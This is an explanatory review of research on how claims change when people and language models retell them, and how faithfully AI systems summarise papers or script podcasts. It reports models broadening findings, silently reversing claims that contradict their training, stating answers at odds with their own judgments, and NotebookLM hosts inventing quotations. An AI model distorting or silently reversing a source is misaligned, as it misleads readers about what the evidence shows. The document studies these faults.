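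Among the facts that survived intact at 64 characters, 29% in the chains were about the participants, compared with 14% in the direct summaries. Conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this shift "tunnel vision". A likely reason is that people who see only a summary cannot tell what the study was for, so they keep whatever looks concrete.

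In one of the papers, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the scientists accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, this point became less clear as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the paper.

Key words from the abstract, such as "mortality", became more likely to survive each step as the chain went on, while facts became less likely to. A chain can therefore keep a paper's vocabulary but lose its finding, and someone who checks a retelling by matching words may not notice. Still, of two equally good summaries, the one with more of the paper's own key words lost fewer facts in the later steps.

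Summaries made from the best version at the previous step kept most kinds of fact at least as well as summaries made from the original abstract, though they kept the paper's conclusion less well. This may be because a clear 500-character text is easier to shorten than 2,000 characters of jargon. Summaries made from the worst version did much worse. Knowing the topic helped people who read the original to keep facts, but made no clear difference in the chains, perhaps because the facts had already been lost.

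The researchers asked lay workers to halve a text each time, and science reporters would presumably do better. But the study is unusually informative because it includes a comparison with direct summaries, which is rare in this field.

### Language models translating and rephrasing

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran longer chains with language models. A model translated an English text into another language and back, then did the same with its own output, for 100 rounds. The texts were 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were two small open ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Five standard scores measured how close the wording and meaning stayed to the original. The team measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into single statements and uses another model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet,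 to check each one against the original. FActScore checks only the statements that remain, so it can miss a qualifier that has disappeared completely.

The loss depended on the language. On the news stories, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, although the estimates are rough. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in some languages. This fits better than their other explanation, that languages in the Latin alphabet did better, because Vietnamese also uses that alphabet but did worse than Chinese in all three of Mistral's tests.

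One Thai chain began with a story about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number 50,000 remained throughout, and a reader might have taken its exactness as a sign of care.

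In the hardest version, each round translated the text through four other languages and back to English, with the two models taking random turns. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, the original supported only about 5% of the statements in the text. The team also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English, telling them to preserve the full meaning. Accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds, and mixing models made the decline worse.

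A lower temperature and a stricter prompt both slowed the decay. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling. The stricter prompt forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail.

The levelling off makes sense because, with almost no randomness involved, a model that has once returned a text unchanged will keep doing so, and r is 1 from then on. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from simulations and theory, in which repeatedly paraphrased or translated text either diverges or falls into a cycle.

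Mohamed and colleagues tested only models of seven to nine billion parameters, far weaker than those that now write summaries, so the loss rates they measured are no guide to current products. The benefit of strict instructions is more likely to carry over, since it also appears in studies of other models.

### Random loss and drift in one direction

The errors in the lorry story had no particular direction, and another run would probably have produced different ones. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses this kind of random loss with a very simple model, which learns which words follow which in a body of text, generates new text, and then learns from its own output. Although the loss is random, rare words and phrases disappear first, because a phrase that occurs once may by chance be missing from the next generation, and then it cannot return. The share of text that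 the model replaces each time affects how fast this happens but not the end result. A caveat that a report states only once is vulnerable in a similar way.

Small changes in a consistent direction add up instead of cancelling out. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews experiments in which each person learned a made-up language from the previous learner's output. Each learner had only a weak tendency to regularise the language, but by the end of the chains all its unpredictable variation had gone.

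Researchers can tell the two apart by starting chains from very different texts and checking whether they end up similar. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with six models, 20 texts and chains of 50 steps. They scored the texts for length, difficulty, positive tone and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. For each score they fitted a straight line, final = I + s × initial. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the property. If s is 0, every text ends at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves texts toward the value I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. If I is 2 and s is 0.5, for example, a text that starts at 10 moves to 7, then to 5.5, and gradually approaches 4.

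Toxicity had the strongest attractor, close to zero. The direction of other changes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The pull toward attractors grew as instructions became looser, from rephrasing a text to taking inspiration from it to continuing it. Turning a report into a chatty podcast is a looser task than paraphrasing it, so one would expect more drift.

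Results after one retelling were also a poor guide to results after many. In one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after a single step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of an earlier 15-step telephone game under three sets of instructions, one with no demand for accuracy, to see how far the apparent rumour effect depended on the prompt.

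### Do retellings become more certain?

Of the four elements of a claim, certainty is where consistent drift would matter most. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models repeatedly paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model compared each paraphrase with the original, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The effect built up in the sentences from radiology reports, where Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

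If each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the sentences still unchanged, 67% would have been more certain after five rounds. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are harder to change, or that later paraphrases sometimes undo the change. The measure is also a little unreliable, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another, though the judging model matched their average view better than a typical single person did.

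Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that hedged texts became more assertive and confident texts less so as AI retold them. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. They passed each version through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing each copy to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, and ran every chain 100 times. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4, with 0.6 points between the extremes.

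These results are compatible. Scientific sentences usually contain hedges, so a pull towards moderate confidence would mostly make them sound more certain, but it would tone down an advertisement. PulseAugur's item changed the complaint about NotebookLM in both ways. A cautious system card and a boastful product launch would end up sounding about equally sure, and readers would lose a useful clue to how strong the evidence was.

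In a follow-up test, readers found the levelled versions more credible. They rated the hedged sweetener text 3.8 out of 7 in its original form and 4.4 after the chain, and the confident text's rating also rose. Some of the gain probably reflects better prose, because the originals were deliberately worded oddly. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and another said that doubting them was "pure delusion".

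### Which content survives

Repeated retelling also favours some facts over others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier experiments with people and asked it to shorten them three times in a row. Like the people, it kept more of the negative events than the positive ones, and more social information than other details. It also kept more of what fitted gender stereotypes. When a man in a story took an old woman's bag, the retellings mostly presented this as something bad, such as theft, instead of leaving it ambiguous or having him help her.

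One text was a consumer report on a running shoe. It included statements that the strap could cause sprained ankles, that the fabric might smell, and that the maker analysed how customers run. The share of threat-related statements that survived was about 52 percentage points higher than the share of other statements, the largest gap found. In another story, negative events survived more often than positive ones, by about 12 points. A retelling of a safety report with the same bias would keep the alarming result and drop the neutral details of how testers obtained it.

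*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of research on cultural evolution, notes that models probably acquired these biases from text that people wrote. There is less evidence for the biases in models than in people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran each chain five times on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, whereas *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes 360 human chains with 1,080 participants. The human study also compared versions of a story that differed in only one detail, which makes it easier to tell what caused differences in the retellings.

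For a newer model, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. After 100 steps an average of 8.8 remained:

| Survival after 100 steps | Kinds of detail | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Over half, or close to it | Place, organisation, sums of money, quantities | More than 100 |
| About a quarter to a half | Vote count, dates, people's names | 7 to 57 |
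| Less than a quarter | Percentages, quotations, durations, people's claims, hedges | 1 to 3 |

Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. If it had continued at the same rate, only about a tenth of one detail would have been left at the end. This shows on a large scale that some details survive retelling better than others. The weak ones disappeared early, and the core hardly changed. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details.

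Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that hedges disappear while the statements they qualify remain, which would make claims sound more certain. But in their own figures, the councillor's and the mayor's objections disappeared as fast as the hedges did, so much of the loss probably came from dropping whole objections, along with the people who made them. In another of their experiments, a text set out three views on data privacy, with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". On average, less than one of the three views survived, and the final texts tended to present a framework of factors instead of a disagreement between people.

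This study did not compare the retold texts with direct summaries. The final texts had shrunk to about 50 words, and a single 50-word summary of the article would also have dropped most of the quotations and percentages. So the experiment shows what disappears, but not how much of the loss is due to the chain, which the study of medical abstracts could measure.

The newer model also treated emotion differently from the older one. Gemini muted strong feeling in posts about a change of job, and disgust almost disappeared. Anxiety was still the main emotion in 96% of texts after 100 steps, but after the model rewrote them for a human reader, it was the main emotion in only 27%, and 55% had become hopeful. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a retelling can keep bad events without keeping a worried tone. But it is a reason not to assume that AI retellings always make a risk sound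 worse.

### How far this resembles real media

News is seldom retold 100 times. A press release that passes through a news agency, a newspaper and an AI summary is retold three times, so the first few steps of these experiments are the most relevant. Most of the loss also occurred in those steps. The results at step 100 mainly show the direction in which repeated retelling changes a text.

Real retellings also branch, whereas Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave each summary a single successor to save money. One news agency story can supply every national newspaper, and most of the supportive citation paths in Greenberg's study ran through one review. In such a network, the quality of a few widely copied versions matters more than the average r.

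Many retellings draw on several sources at once, which none of these experiments allowed. If three reports each keep a qualifier independently with probability 0.33, at least one of them has it with probability 0.70. A writer who reads all three, and who notices and keeps the qualifier with probability 0.8 when it is there, will include it 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a writer who reads only one. The 56% is a best case, because a writer who sees the qualifier in only one of three reports may well follow the other two. If all three reports copied a version that had already lost the qualifier, reading more of them does not help, although their agreement may look like confirmation.

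Ghafouri and Ferrara, like Perez and colleagues, acknowledge that real exchanges mix people and machines with different instructions. A journalist in the chain can phone the original source, and an AI service can retrieve the original paper. Either step would end the chain and start a new one.

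## Controlled tests of AI summaries

An AI service that summarizes the original paper avoids the losses that come from repeated retelling, but its summary can still change the claim. Researchers can measure that change by giving a model a text and comparing the summary with the original. Broadcasters' audits of AI assistants are less controlled because the assistants find their own material.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether AI summaries of scientific papers state results more broadly than the originals. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals, such as the *Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. They began with four models that were popular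 in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025.

They looked for three kinds of broadening:

- Past tense turned into present. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- A described result turned into advice. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".
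- A limited group turned into everyone. One abstract reported that disinformation had harmed "participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".

### What counts as broadening

A text counted as generalised if its conclusions contained any of the three, so the measure treats very different changes alike. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" and kept the patient group, the comparison and the cautious verb. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 made a much larger change when it summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial's conclusion did not mention safety, and was that two particular weekly doses had controlled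 blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index.

Many of the changes the measure picks up are changes of tense. In the detailed counts for the four older models, the number of summaries that newly broadened a conclusion equals the number that switched from past to present tense, for every model and every instruction. The definitions almost guarantee this, since Peters and Chin-Yee define a statement about a whole category as present-tense, and advice is nearly always in the present tense too.

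Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that readers expect a summary to interpret, and that the study cannot distinguish an unwarranted stretch from a reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee say they took the original text as the standard and did not judge whether a broader claim was justified. Grawitch also argues that abstracts are an unfairly strict standard because they are so cautious. That fits the medical abstracts, of which only 20 in 100 already contained a generalised conclusion, but 88 in 100 abstracts from the general science journals did.

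Some evidence also suggests that abstracts state findings more strongly than the papers themselves do. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

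Grawitch's objection has less force when the subject is software, because a change from "failed" to "fails" hides the date of the test.

### Ten models and three instructions

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models three instructions. One was a plain request for a summary. Another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the percentages of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

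| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
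| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The paper's best-known range, 26% to 73%, covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Each figure is the share in the table minus the 20% of abstracts that were already broad. The 26% comes from DeepSeek with the plain request, and the 73% comes from LLaMA 3.3 when asked for accuracy. The other seven models were never more than 36 points above the abstracts.

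Overall, asking the models for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by about 1.9. The increase was largest in DeepSeek, while the odds fell in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested this. The instruction may also be too vague, because few people would call a change of tense an inaccuracy. That could explain why it didn't help, but not why generalisation increased. A much more specific instruction did reduce errors in the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, lowering the temperature to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

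Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models broadened claims significantly and that the Claude models did not. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, produced 41 generalised summaries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40. Neither result meets the paper's significance threshold for this analysis. With the plain request, the Claude models' counts also rise with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40, which fits the paper's broader finding that newer models tended to do worse.

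The authors suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible cause, which is that models interpret broad statements in the source more widely than the scientists meant them.

Some of the paper's comparisons sound larger than they are because it presents odds ratios as likelihoods. It describes LLaMA 3.3 as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but the shares were 89% and 20% respectively, a ratio of about 4.5.

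### Who wrote the human summaries

The paper's most quoted result is that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations. This comes from the smaller part of the study, in which GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of 100 full articles on clinical research. This part included no Claude or LLaMA models. The odds ratio was 4.85, with a plausible range from 3.06 to 7.70. If 20% of the human summaries had been broad, that ratio would put the AI summaries at about 55%, less than three times as many. The ratio is also an average across models that differed widely, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, to about 29 for DeepSeek.

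The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest linked to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Peters and Chin-Yee describe its writers as experts in the field writing for other experts. Their summaries did not generalise measurably more than the original articles, which makes them a demanding standard. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, and a digest for doctors probably does the same, so house style may explain part of the gap between the human and AI summaries.

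Most people do not get their medical news from such a digest. Peters and Chin-Yee expect university press offices to generalise more often, because they have reasons to promote their research. The British press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied support this. Comparing AI summaries with press releases would probably show a smaller gap, and might show none.

### What the press release changed

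The study's own publicity has the same problem. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release from Peters's university, Utrecht, states in its first paragraph that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in "up to 73 per cent of the cases". The paper measured whether the summaries' conclusions were broader than those in the source texts, and deliberately did not assess whether they were wrong. The 73% figure is for one model given one instruction on medical abstracts, and the first paragraph indicates those conditions only with the words "up to".

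The release repeats the "nearly five times" result almost word for word, so the scientists were the first to confuse odds with likelihood. But it compares chatbots with "their human counterparts" and omits that these were specialists writing for doctors. It keeps several other limits, including the count of six models in ten, Peters's comment that the differences were often subtle, and a recommendation of Claude. Its headline is a generalised conclusion by the study's rules, because it states the results of tests from 2024 and 2025 in the present tense.

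News outlets departed further from the paper. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the "five times" figure to all 4,900 summaries and to LLaMA, which was not in the human comparison. *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, on the science news portal Scimex, more carefully attributed the figure to "some chatbots", but also placed it right after the total of 4,900.

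### Do newer models still overstate?

All ten models now have successors, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the experiment on current models. Grawitch tried the three instructions on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. This is weak evidence at most, because the only text tested was Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The evidence on related faults is stronger.

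The closest test is in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which asked GPT-6 and recent Claude models whether particular research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. These papers appeared after the models were trained, so the models could not have learned the answers. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had been studied "substantially" and cited a paper, but that paper had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

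On these questions, the models claimed 43 times that a paper answered the question completely or in all but one important respect, and 34 of those claims were wrong. These overstatements are another form of overgeneralisation, because they credit a study with covering conditions it never tested. They also make newer work look less original than it is.

The models could usually recognise the mistake. When Zyskind had them check each cited paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Asking a model to check a finished claim against its source therefore seems much more useful than telling it beforehand to be accurate.

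Zyskind also compared 22 models that had received the same papers. The more capable models were better at judging whether a question was open when they had to answer yes or no, but they showed a larger gap between that judgment and what they plainly stated in ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the conference questions to be open but clearly said so in only 8% of its ordinary answers. More capable models don't automatically report findings more faithfully, which is consistent with the trend Peters and Chin-Yee saw in 2025.

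Broader comparisons also find shortcomings in models from 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, on material ranging from news and popular science to European Union law. Crowd workers, who did not know which summary was which, ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while those by GPT and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence.

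The popular science texts gave a different result when the researchers used software to check individual claims. When they counted every claim absent from the source paper as an error, the human texts scored below the models' average. The human texts' scores recovered when the researchers accepted outside evidence, because the human writers had added background that was true but not in the paper. The models were on average more faithful to the source in the strict sense, though a reader might still learn more from the human version.

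None of these scores measures overgeneralisation directly. A checker may well accept "the treatment is effective" as supported by a trial that covered only one dose for six months.

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main failing across the 1,800 summaries and for each model. Connecting the models to a database of medical research raised the automatic faithfulness score by only 0.013.

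### When a source contradicts the model's training

Models can also weaken or even reverse a claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. One version agreed with what models generally treat as true, and the other contradicted it. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. The task was only to summarise, so the researchers wanted models to report even false claims as written, with or without a separate warning.

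Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to about 99% of the documents that agreed with its training and 67% of those that did not. When documents made false claims about sensitive subjects such as health, it mostly reported the claim or openly refused, and it silently reversed the claim in 1.3% of cases. Tulu-3 70B, an open research model, silently reversed such claims in 47% of cases, up from 6% before it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Unlike an open refusal, which shows readers that something is missing, a silent reversal leaves them believing the opposite of what the source claims.

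On contested or unsettled questions, where a model has no firm prior answer, the gap between the two versions was close to zero. That is reassuring for most new research. But a new result, including one about AI, might fare worse if it contradicts something well established in a model's training data, a case Zahraei and colleagues did not test.

### AI research and system cards

No published test seems to have measured how faithfully AI tools summarise system cards or AI safety papers. Zyskind's conference questions come from AI research, but not specifically from safety research. *SciZoom* (2026) uses 44,946 papers from four AI conferences to test how well models can condense a paper, sometimes to a six-hundredth of its length. It reports that this is still difficult for the best models, but does not give separate results for safety papers.

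Length may be a particular problem for system cards. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, when DeepSeek was given a plain request for a summary, its odds of producing a generalised conclusion were about 3 times those of the original text for medical abstracts and about 41 times for full medical articles. For ChatGPT-4o the figures were 9 and 24. The abstracts and the articles came from different sets of papers, so length is not the only possible explanation. Still, a long document gives a summariser more conditions to leave out, and system cards contain many conditions.

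### Evidence in favour of AI summaries

Other studies have found AI summaries as good as human ones, or better. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites Van Veen and colleagues, who had models summarise radiology reports and patient records. The AI summaries were comparable to those of medical experts in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in the rest. This doesn't contradict the findings on overgeneralisation, because a summary of one patient's radiology report cannot extend a result from a small group to everyone. The checklist also gives rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies, so the task and the method matter a great deal.

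*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compares AI and expert summaries of an agreed medical guideline on knee rehabilitation. The ratings were generally high, but the sample was small and the reviewers had helped write the guideline. The authors warn that their result does not show that AI and expert summaries are equivalent.

The strongest favourable result is for OpenScholar, a specialised model designed to avoid invented content. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that, in a *Nature* study, experts in four fields preferred its research summaries to those of doctoral students and postdocs, and that each OpenScholar summary cost less than a penny. Busy readers can seldom get a human-written literature review on demand at any price, so their alternative is often no summary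 at all.

Readers' preferences are a weak test of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Liu and colleagues point out that readers asked to pick the better of two summaries may be choosing the more fluent one. They think this helps explain why earlier studies, such as Pu and colleagues' in 2023, found that people preferred AI summaries to human ones.

Measuring what readers learn is a better test of usefulness. In *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), 30 science and engineering students answered questions about 30 research topics before and after reading a human-written text. The median score after reading was about 80% for news articles and 78% for abstracts, a difference too small to matter. They learned much less from social media posts. The team then used a simulated reader to select the AI-written articles that seemed likely to teach the most. People who read those articles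 answered more questions correctly than people who read articles from a strong AI baseline. This shows that developers can make AI science writing more instructive, but not that it teaches more than human writing. The questions came from the abstracts, so they test whether readers learned the main findings, not whether they would overgeneralize them.

*Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short AI summaries of papers varied greatly in length and could be less readable than the abstracts. Text that is easier to read may also teach people less. *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online article on what AI summaries omit, cites experiments by Melumad and Yun (2025) with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web.

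## Controlled tests of AI-generated podcasts

To make a podcast from a document, software has to summarise the document and then rewrite the summary as a conversation, so a claim can change at each step. Most researchers who have tested such podcasts used Google's Audio Overview, which has two synthetic hosts. They knew it as part of NotebookLM, which Google renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*).

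### From a document to a conversation

Parsa Hejabi, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, told Straight Arrow News that AI podcast generators usually work in four steps. They extract the main information from the source, rank it by importance, write a script with added transitions, explanations and a conclusion, and use a text-to-speech model to read the script aloud. Extraction can miss information, the ranking can favour one side of a dispute, the script can contain invented links or metaphors, and the voices can add emotion that the source lacks.

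When Google launched Audio Overview, a separate model produced the speech. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024) reports that this model received a script with speaker changes marked and could produce two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds. Google trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, then on unscripted conversations between voice actors, including their "umm"s and "aah"s. A human guest who hesitates before a claim may be showing doubt, but the AI hosts' hesitations imitate ordinary speech and don't indicate how sure the source was. The Decoder's *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production* reports that Gemini itself now generates the audio, so writing the script and producing the speech may now be less separate.

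Attribution can be lost at any of the first three steps. For example, if a source says "the developer reports that its model refused 95% of harmful requests", the extraction step may keep only the 95%. If the developer's name is kept, the ranking step may still rank it below the number. The script may then leave out the source because "it refuses 95% of harmful requests" sounds more conversational. The speech step can mispronounce a name but should not remove one.

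Straight Arrow News reports that attribution can disappear when software compresses information. A summary box on the same page credits Hejabi with the stronger claim that this loss makes contested claims sound like established fact, but the article doesn't quote him on this. Nobody seems to have measured which step loses the most names.

In print, a reader can follow a small number after a sentence to the source with almost no effort. A podcast host has to name the source aloud, which takes time and interrupts the conversation, and a listener who is driving cannot look it up. NotebookLM's written answers include citations and quotations, as Wang stressed at the launch, and Google suggests on its help page that listeners consult them while the audio plays. Anyone who receives a link to the audio also needs access to the full notebook, so they can reach the sources. But users can also download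 the audio file and share it by itself, and then listeners have only what the hosts mention.

### Scoring scripts turn by turn

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) reports the largest test of whether podcast scripts stick to their source documents. The test used 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five language models turned these into scripts in which a host interviews an expert. GPT-4o, one of the five, then rated each speaking turn from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it. A script's score is the average over its turns.

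GPT-4o's own scripts scored highest, with an average of 3.89, followed by those of the open model Qwen2.5-32B with 3.75. Two open models more than twice the size of Qwen2.5-32B scored no higher. Across all five models, academic papers had the lowest average, 3.38, and policy documents the highest, 4.05.

Dutta and colleagues also gave the scale to human raters, with definitions. A 5 means that the document explicitly supports every claim and question in the turn, a 4 allows very minor inferences, and a 3 means that the turn includes some unsupported claims or examples. An average of 3.89 could therefore describe a script that goes slightly beyond the document in nearly every turn, or one in which 72% of turns are fully supported and 28% have no support at all (0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 1 = 3.88). The second script would mislead listeners far more, despite having almost the same average. The lowest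 rating also covers both turns that contradict the document and turns that are merely off topic.

Ten students rated 328 turns from 30 of the documents as a check on GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.63, which means they account for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings. The best of the older automatic measures, which counts overlapping words, reached 0.43. GPT-4o's scores are therefore accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of turns, but not to judge a single turn. GPT-4o may have favoured its own writing, but Qwen2.5-72B also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when the researchers used it as the judge instead.

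Dutta and colleagues think the differences between fields reflect the models' prior knowledge. NotebookLM's podcast on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, fits this explanation. It correctly mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, though ChatGPT came out five years after the paper. In training, models learn a great deal about famous research beyond what the papers contain, and probably much less about the average government report.

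All five models in the study, including GPT-4o from 2024, are now old, and current models may well score higher. The study also did not measure attribution, so a turn such as "the new method halves the error rate" could score 5 whether or not the speaker mentions who measured it. The format may encourage this omission, because the second speaker plays an expert and listeners may take a finding as the expert's own knowledge. The researchers worked only with transcripts, so they did not test the effect of the voices.

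### Detecting and rewriting unsupported turns

Dutta and colleagues also built a remedy, which they call catch-n-repair. To get examples of bad turns, they told the open model LLaMA-3.1-70B to write scripts with outside knowledge, tangents and plausible but unsupported details. The same model then graded every turn. Turns graded 4 or 5 counted as faithful and the rest as unfaithful, which gave 17,561 faithful and 9,436 unfaithful examples. The researchers used these to train a much smaller model to label a turn by comparing it with the document.

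As a model writes a new podcast, this detector checks each turn. If it flags one, the model must rewrite that turn, using only facts stated in the document, before writing the next. Each turn builds on those before it, so an early correction can keep an invented claim from spreading through the rest of the conversation. The method doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, so it also works with commercial models.

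The average score of GPT-4o's scripts rose modestly, from 4.2 to 4.4 on 20 test documents from the five fields and from 4.0 to 4.4 on 20 others, such as exam evaluations and documents on business practices. One limit is the detector, which had an F1 score of 80% for faithful turns but 67% for unfaithful ones. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The detector also reads only the first part of very long documents, so it could wrongly flag a statement that comes from a later page. Most scripts covered their documents almost as fully after the repairs as before.

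Some of the repairs matter little to a listener. In one example, a handout for an environmental science course led the host to ask why understanding human impacts on the environment is so important. The method replaced this question with a turn about the coursework. Any interviewer might ask the original question, and a higher score for the replacement doesn't mean that listeners learn more.

Still, checking finished statements one at a time is a promising approach, as Zyskind's tests with research questions also suggested.

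### A blank page and a Norwegian budget

Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, looked for inputs that would expose how NotebookLM makes its podcasts. One was a blank PDF, from which Rettberg generated 20 episodes. Most sounded convincing, but in several the hosts read out what appear to be Google's instructions as if they were part of the document. One host said that the document "argues that summarize key arguments information from untitled dot pdf". The other host claimed to be especially struck by a passage that was an instruction to "include at least one specific detail or quote" that listeners would find memorable or surprising.

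In another episode, the model put a quotation it had made up in the same place: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance". Rettberg searched the web and a large archive of books and did not find the sentence. In a third episode, the quotation was "xx", which the hosts treated as a mystery.

The instruction to include a surprising detail probably affects ordinary episodes too, even though people rarely upload blank pages in practice and a real document usually contains something to quote. A script written to that instruction will tend to emphasise the most startling result in a safety report over the description of how testers obtained it.

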